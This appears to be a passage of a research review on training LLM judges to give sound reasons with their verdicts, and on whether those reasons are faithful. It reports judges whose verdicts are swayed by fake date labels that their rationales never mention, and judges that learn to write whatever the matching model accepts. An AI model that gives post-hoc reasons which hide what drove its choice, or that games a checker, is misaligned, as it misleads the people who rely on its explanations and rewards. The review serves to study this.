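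The team trained one judge on verdicts alone. The R-Align judge received a reward of 1 if its verdict was right and its rationale passed, and 0 otherwise. The table gives results on HelpSteer3, in percent.

| Judge | Accuracy | Right verdicts with wrong reasons | Verdict and reasons both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| Trained on verdicts | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 |
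| Trained with R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 |

Training on verdicts raised accuracy by 1.4 points, but the share of all pairs for which the judge gave both a right verdict and sound reasons fell by 4.4 points, so accuracy alone would make the training look like an improvement.

Lai and colleagues argue that wrong reasons also harm the language models that learn from these judges. They trained one eight-billion-parameter model with the untrained Qwen3 judge and another with the judge RRM-32B. RRM-32B was slightly more accurate on HelpSteer3, at 74.7%, but 59.0% of its right verdicts had wrong reasons. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, yet the quality of the model trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Across all the judges they tested, the share of judgments with both the right verdict and the right reasons correlated at 0.947 with the quality of the resulting language model, while accuracy correlated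 at 0.366.

That contrast seems to depend heavily on RRM-32B. For the six other judges, the published scores give correlations of about 0.90 and 0.81, so accuracy does nearly as well. Still, R-Align judges produced better language models than verdict-only judges of the same size. Average scores over eight benchmarks were 59.7 versus 57.6 for the smaller judges and 61.7 versus 59.4 for the larger ones.

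### Spreading a few human critiques over many pairs

Wang, Wang and colleagues use a gentler reward:

- 0 for a wrong verdict
- 1 for a right verdict with a flawed critique
- 1 + λ for a right verdict with a sound critique, where λ is between 0 and 1

Output in the wrong format earns −1. A critique counts as sound if its main arguments overlap enough with the human ones. Unlike in the other two methods, a correct verdict with an unsound critique still earns at least half the maximum.

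Most preference data has no human critiques. When the team rewarded the judge's critiques only on pairs that had human ones, the judge did worse than with verdict-only training. So they trained a second model to predict the critique score for the remaining pairs, and kept updating it as the judge's writing changed.

With a seven-billion-parameter judge, removing the critique reward lowered average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 63.4% to 61.6%. (The paper gives the first figure as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The reward changed the critiques more than the accuracy. On the HelpSteer3 validation set, the judge trained with it used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for a judge trained on verdicts. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common, and "comprehensive" and "clear" became less common.

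### The gains in a later comparison

Later work casts doubt on the accuracy gains. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained two base models with several rewards and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3, 4 billion | Gemma 3, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| Verdict and rationale consistency | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues' method | 66.25 | 67.21 |
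| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

The two earlier approaches performed about as well as verdict-only training, or slightly worse. The comparison puts rationale consistency at a disadvantage, because that method could use only the 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs that had human critiques.

EnGRICH, the team's method, trains a model on those critiques to write a checklist for any pair. A second model marks each item as covered, missing or wrong in the judge's critique. If all the judge's attempts at a pair end in the wrong verdict, it gets the marked checklist, but not the answer, and tries again. For Gemma, removing the reward for good critiques lowered average accuracy to about 68.2% and raised the share of right verdicts with flawed critiques from 17.1% to 25.8%. When the team stopped updating the checklist writer during training, accuracy fell to about 66.7%, which is lower than with verdict-only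 training. Rewarding reasons seems to improve the reasons fairly reliably, but whether it improves the verdicts depends on how it's done.

### Another valid reason

All of these studies treat a mismatch with the reference as a flaw, but two people can prefer the same response for different good reasons. In the advertising example, the user wrote "count limit 100" without saying whether that meant words or characters, and the annotators assumed characters. A judge that assumed words would find that every ad complied and could sensibly choose B for naming the product, but its reasons would omit the annotators' point about length.

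Lai and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that it's small in practice, because strong judges rarely fail their check. On HelpSteer3, the failure rate among right verdicts was 11.7% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when both reasoned at length. If good alternative reasons were common, these judges should fail more often. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the reference gives the annotators' reason. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references, and models trained on similar text may tend to give the same explanation. Gemini 3 Pro also had the lowest failure rate, 5.6%, in a test where it did the checking too.

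The ceiling of 0.4 is compatible with these low failure rates because a judge's rationale consistency falls when it omits reasons the annotators listed, even minor ones. If annotators list B's wrong year, needless background and distracting list, a judge that names only the wrong year scores 1/3, even if the wrong year was the deciding reason. We can't tell whether 0.4 is low without knowing how well a second group of annotators matches the first, which Wang, Liu and colleagues don't report.

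The human reasons are also an imperfect standard, because annotators' rationales are short and can be sincere but wrong. A judge could match the annotators' list and still miss what moved them. (The match that Movva and colleagues found between sparse features and annotators' explanations has the same weakness.)

### The matcher is a model too

A language model decides whether two reasons match, and it makes mistakes. Wang, Wang and colleagues checked several matchers against 49 critiques they had labeled by hand.

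| Model | Judges the critique directly | Compares its main arguments with the human critique's |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

Comparing with a human critique clearly helps. The team used GPT-5 mini for training. It was right in 42 of 49 cases (86%), but with so few cases its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the matching for the figures on flawed critiques. Its matching errors are too rare to explain RM-R1's 44%, but they could account for a fair part of Gemini's own 26%.

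Lai and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro with people on 53 correct verdicts and reported an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced their matcher with a stronger model and got almost identical scores for the judges (R² = 0.983), though both matchers could make the same mistakes. Matcher errors matter more in training than in measurement, because a judge can learn to write whatever the matcher accepts. Wang, Wang and colleagues saw this kind of exploitation when they rewarded only the share of human arguments that a critique covered.

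### Whether the reason produced the verdict

Even a perfect match doesn't show that a judge chose a response for the reason it wrote. The judge might choose response A because A is short, but write about factual errors because it has learned that annotators like to read about them. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, their judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Multiplying the verdict's score by the reasons' score makes both right more often, but it doesn't make the verdict depend on the reasons.

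Researchers can test this by adding a cue that should have no influence and checking whether the rationale mentions it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. They attached made-up labels, such as a date of 1950 for one response and 2025 for the other, then swapped the labels without changing the texts. The table gives results for five judges. The shift is how many percentage points more often a judge chose the first response when it had the newer date. The mentions are the share of rationales that referred to the date.

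| Judge | Factual, shift | Factual, mentions | Stories, shift | Stories, mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

On stories, the sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points and never mentioned the date. Across all label types, the average shift was 18 points for factual answers, where 10% of rationales mentioned the label, and 23 points for stories, where 2% did. *The Silent Judge* (2025), a smaller test of GPT-4o and Gemini, found that the justifications never mentioned the labels.

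Preferring a recent answer to a factual question can be sensible, but then an honest rationale would give the date as a reason. Qwen3 also showed the opposite mismatch. It mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its rationales for factual answers, although swapping the ethnicity labels moved its verdicts by only 3 points. Whether a rationale mentions a cue is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the cue influenced the verdict.

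These results may not apply to the judges in the training studies. They come from older models, and Marioriyad and colleagues asked for the verdict before the reason, so the written reason can't have produced the verdict.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) varied what judges wrote before the verdict. Five open models of seven to nine billion parameters compared two paraphrases of a summary by the same language model, with a false author label on each. The judges were then shown the true labels. Those that gave a verdict with a brief explanation changed it in 76% to 85% of cases. Telling judges to work through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first made almost no difference (76% to 82%). When judges had to write notes with quoted evidence, and then score the summaries from those notes without changing the notes, only 5% to 22% of verdicts changed.

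Reasoning before a verdict doesn't guarantee that the verdict depends on the reasoning, but forcing the judge to work from fixed notes seems to help. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and they point out that ignoring labels is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. They also report that explanations changed drastically when the labels did, even when the verdict stayed the same. Their figure for this change deserves little weight, because their formula implies that the old and new explanations have embeddings pointing in largely opposite directions, which is hard to believe of two texts about the same summaries.

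A closer test is to change the reason itself and see whether the verdict changes. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) did this with legal decisions instead of response pairs, and found that seven open models often cited the right law without depending on it. The models named the correct statute or precedent in 67% to 100% of their answers. Replacing that authority with an unrelated one, while keeping the facts of the case the same, changed the verdict at most 22% of the time on one benchmark and 30% to 77% of the time on two others.

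Looking inside a judge doesn't yet show why it chose a response either. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) edited the activations of 41 open judges. They could typically flip a verdict by editing a layer 58% of the way through the network, although the verdict became readable only at about 91%. They also found the pathways that carry position and length biases. But they claim to have shown only what information can be read from a judge and what information can change its verdict, not what information the judge actually used. Their experiments also covered only verdicts, not written rationales.

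*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a more direct method for language models in general. The researchers replace a model's reasoning with an ellipsis, or insert a mistake that implies the opposite answer, and see whether the answer changes. In the running example, a researcher could change "A gives the right year" to "B gives the right year" in the rationale and let the judge continue to its verdict. If the verdict switches to B, the rationale can affect it. If the verdict is still A, it may not depend on the rationale, or the judge may have used the responses to detect that the edited sentence was false.
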